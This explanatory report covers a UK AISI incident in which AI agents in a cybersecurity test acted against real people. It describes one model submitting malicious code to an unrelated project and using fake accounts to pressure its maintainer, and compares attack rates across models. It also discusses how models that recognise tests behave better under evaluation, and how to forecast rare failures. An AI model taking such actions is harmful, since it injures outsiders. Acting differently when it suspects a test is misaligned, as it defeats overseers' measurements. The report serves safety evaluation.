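In July 2026 a safety test went wrong, giving researchers a known failure to measure across successive models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. It ran the challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

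In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the challenge and created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. In its written reasoning, the model treated the people it was targeting as simulated characters.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Agents on long tasks work from a running summary of what they have done, because the full record becomes too long. The team took the summary from just before the model submitted the code, edited it and let the model continue from there. A second program simulated the responses from the internet, so nothing reached a real person.

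The edits added evidence that the maintainer was a real human with no connection to the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack was out of scope and would do harm. But when it continued the task without being asked, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 edits. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 samples.

The model evidently had the relevant knowledge, since it answered correctly when asked, so more training examples showing that such attacks harm people might change little. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its training in good conduct may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, although they couldn't see the details of that training. Several of Waymo's faults looked similar from outside, in that the software detected a hazard but then prioritized something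 else.

### Newer models and the suspicion of a test

To find out how common the behaviour was, the team wrote 100 simulated scenarios of the same general kind and ran eight models through them. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Developer | Attempted an attack | Main reason for not attacking |
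|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

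The failure rate fell from 60 percent in Mythos 5 to almost zero in Anthropic's later models, but it rose in OpenAI's. GPT-5.5 never attempted an attack, but the main reason it gave was practical obstacles, which a more capable successor may overcome. A low failure rate can simply mean that a system is not yet able to fail in that way.

The improvement at Anthropic is hard to interpret because models that suspect a test of their conduct generally don't attack, and the newer models suspected one much more often. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2 percent of its runs. When the team asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it correctly identified a test of conduct 45 percent of the time. Both rates were much higher for the newer Anthropic models.

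Suppose a new model has the same tendency as Mythos 5 and attacks in 60 percent of cases when it does not suspect a test. If it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, its measured attack rate is 6 percent. That looks like a tenfold improvement, but the rate could still be 60 percent in real use, where there is no test to recognise.

Suspicion can also make the test overstate the danger, because a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may attack thinking that nobody can be hurt. In 89 percent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so its 32 percent may be too high. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the attacks were outside its assigned task either way. They advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model says that its environment is fake, because Mythos 5 had said the same about real people.

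The institute says it can't confidently attribute the improvement to better training, but it doesn't claim that awareness explains all of it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or awareness explains the improvement. When Anthropic replayed a separate incident of its own for *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at what the company called "concerning rates".

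The programs tested in the face audits sort photographs and don't behave differently for an auditor. A language model might, so a before-and-after comparison works only if the test looks the same to both versions. That is getting harder to arrange. In earlier tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, UK AISI found that every model it examined could, when asked, reliably tell the test scenarios from records of real use.

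### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

All of these failures were common enough to measure. A behaviour that occurs once in a million requests will probably not appear in a test of 10,000, and finding no failures in such a test shows only that the rate is below about 0.03 percent. A chatbot that receives a billion requests a month could still fail up to 300,000 times monthly within that limit.

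*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gets more information from a small test by estimating each request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the request produces the bad behaviour. A language model chooses its words at random according to probabilities it calculates, so the same request can produce harmless or harmful replies at different times. Nearly all elicitation probabilities are tiny. The method uses the largest ones to forecast how the maximum grows as the number of requests increases.

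Suppose that the riskiest of 100 test requests has a one in a billion chance of producing instructions for a dangerous chemical. The riskiest of 1,000 has a one in a million chance, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. A tester who read all 10,000 replies would almost certainly find nothing wrong. But the number of zeros in the odds falls by a third with each tenfold increase in requests. If that continues, the riskiest of a million requests will have a chance of about one in 60, and the riskiest of 10 million about one in 15. The developer therefore has a warning before the first failure occurs, and can look at the riskiest requests in the sample to see what they have in common.

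The paper found that such forecasts could hold across up to three orders of magnitude, for instance from a thousand requests to a million. Wu and Hilton (2024) had estimated the chance that a model produces one specific token, and the paper extends this idea to broader classes of behaviour.

Unlike the Good–Turing estimate, this method works before any failure has occurred, but testers have to name the behaviour in advance. They can forecast failures such as giving instructions for making a chemical weapon, but not a kind of failure nobody has thought of.

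The extrapolation also assumes that the riskiest requests in a million are more extreme versions of the riskiest in a thousand. It would miss a separate cause, such as an odd phrase that reliably triggers the behaviour but appears in no test request. The sample must also resemble real use. If a model behaves better when its input looks like a test, the probabilities measured in testing may be too low.
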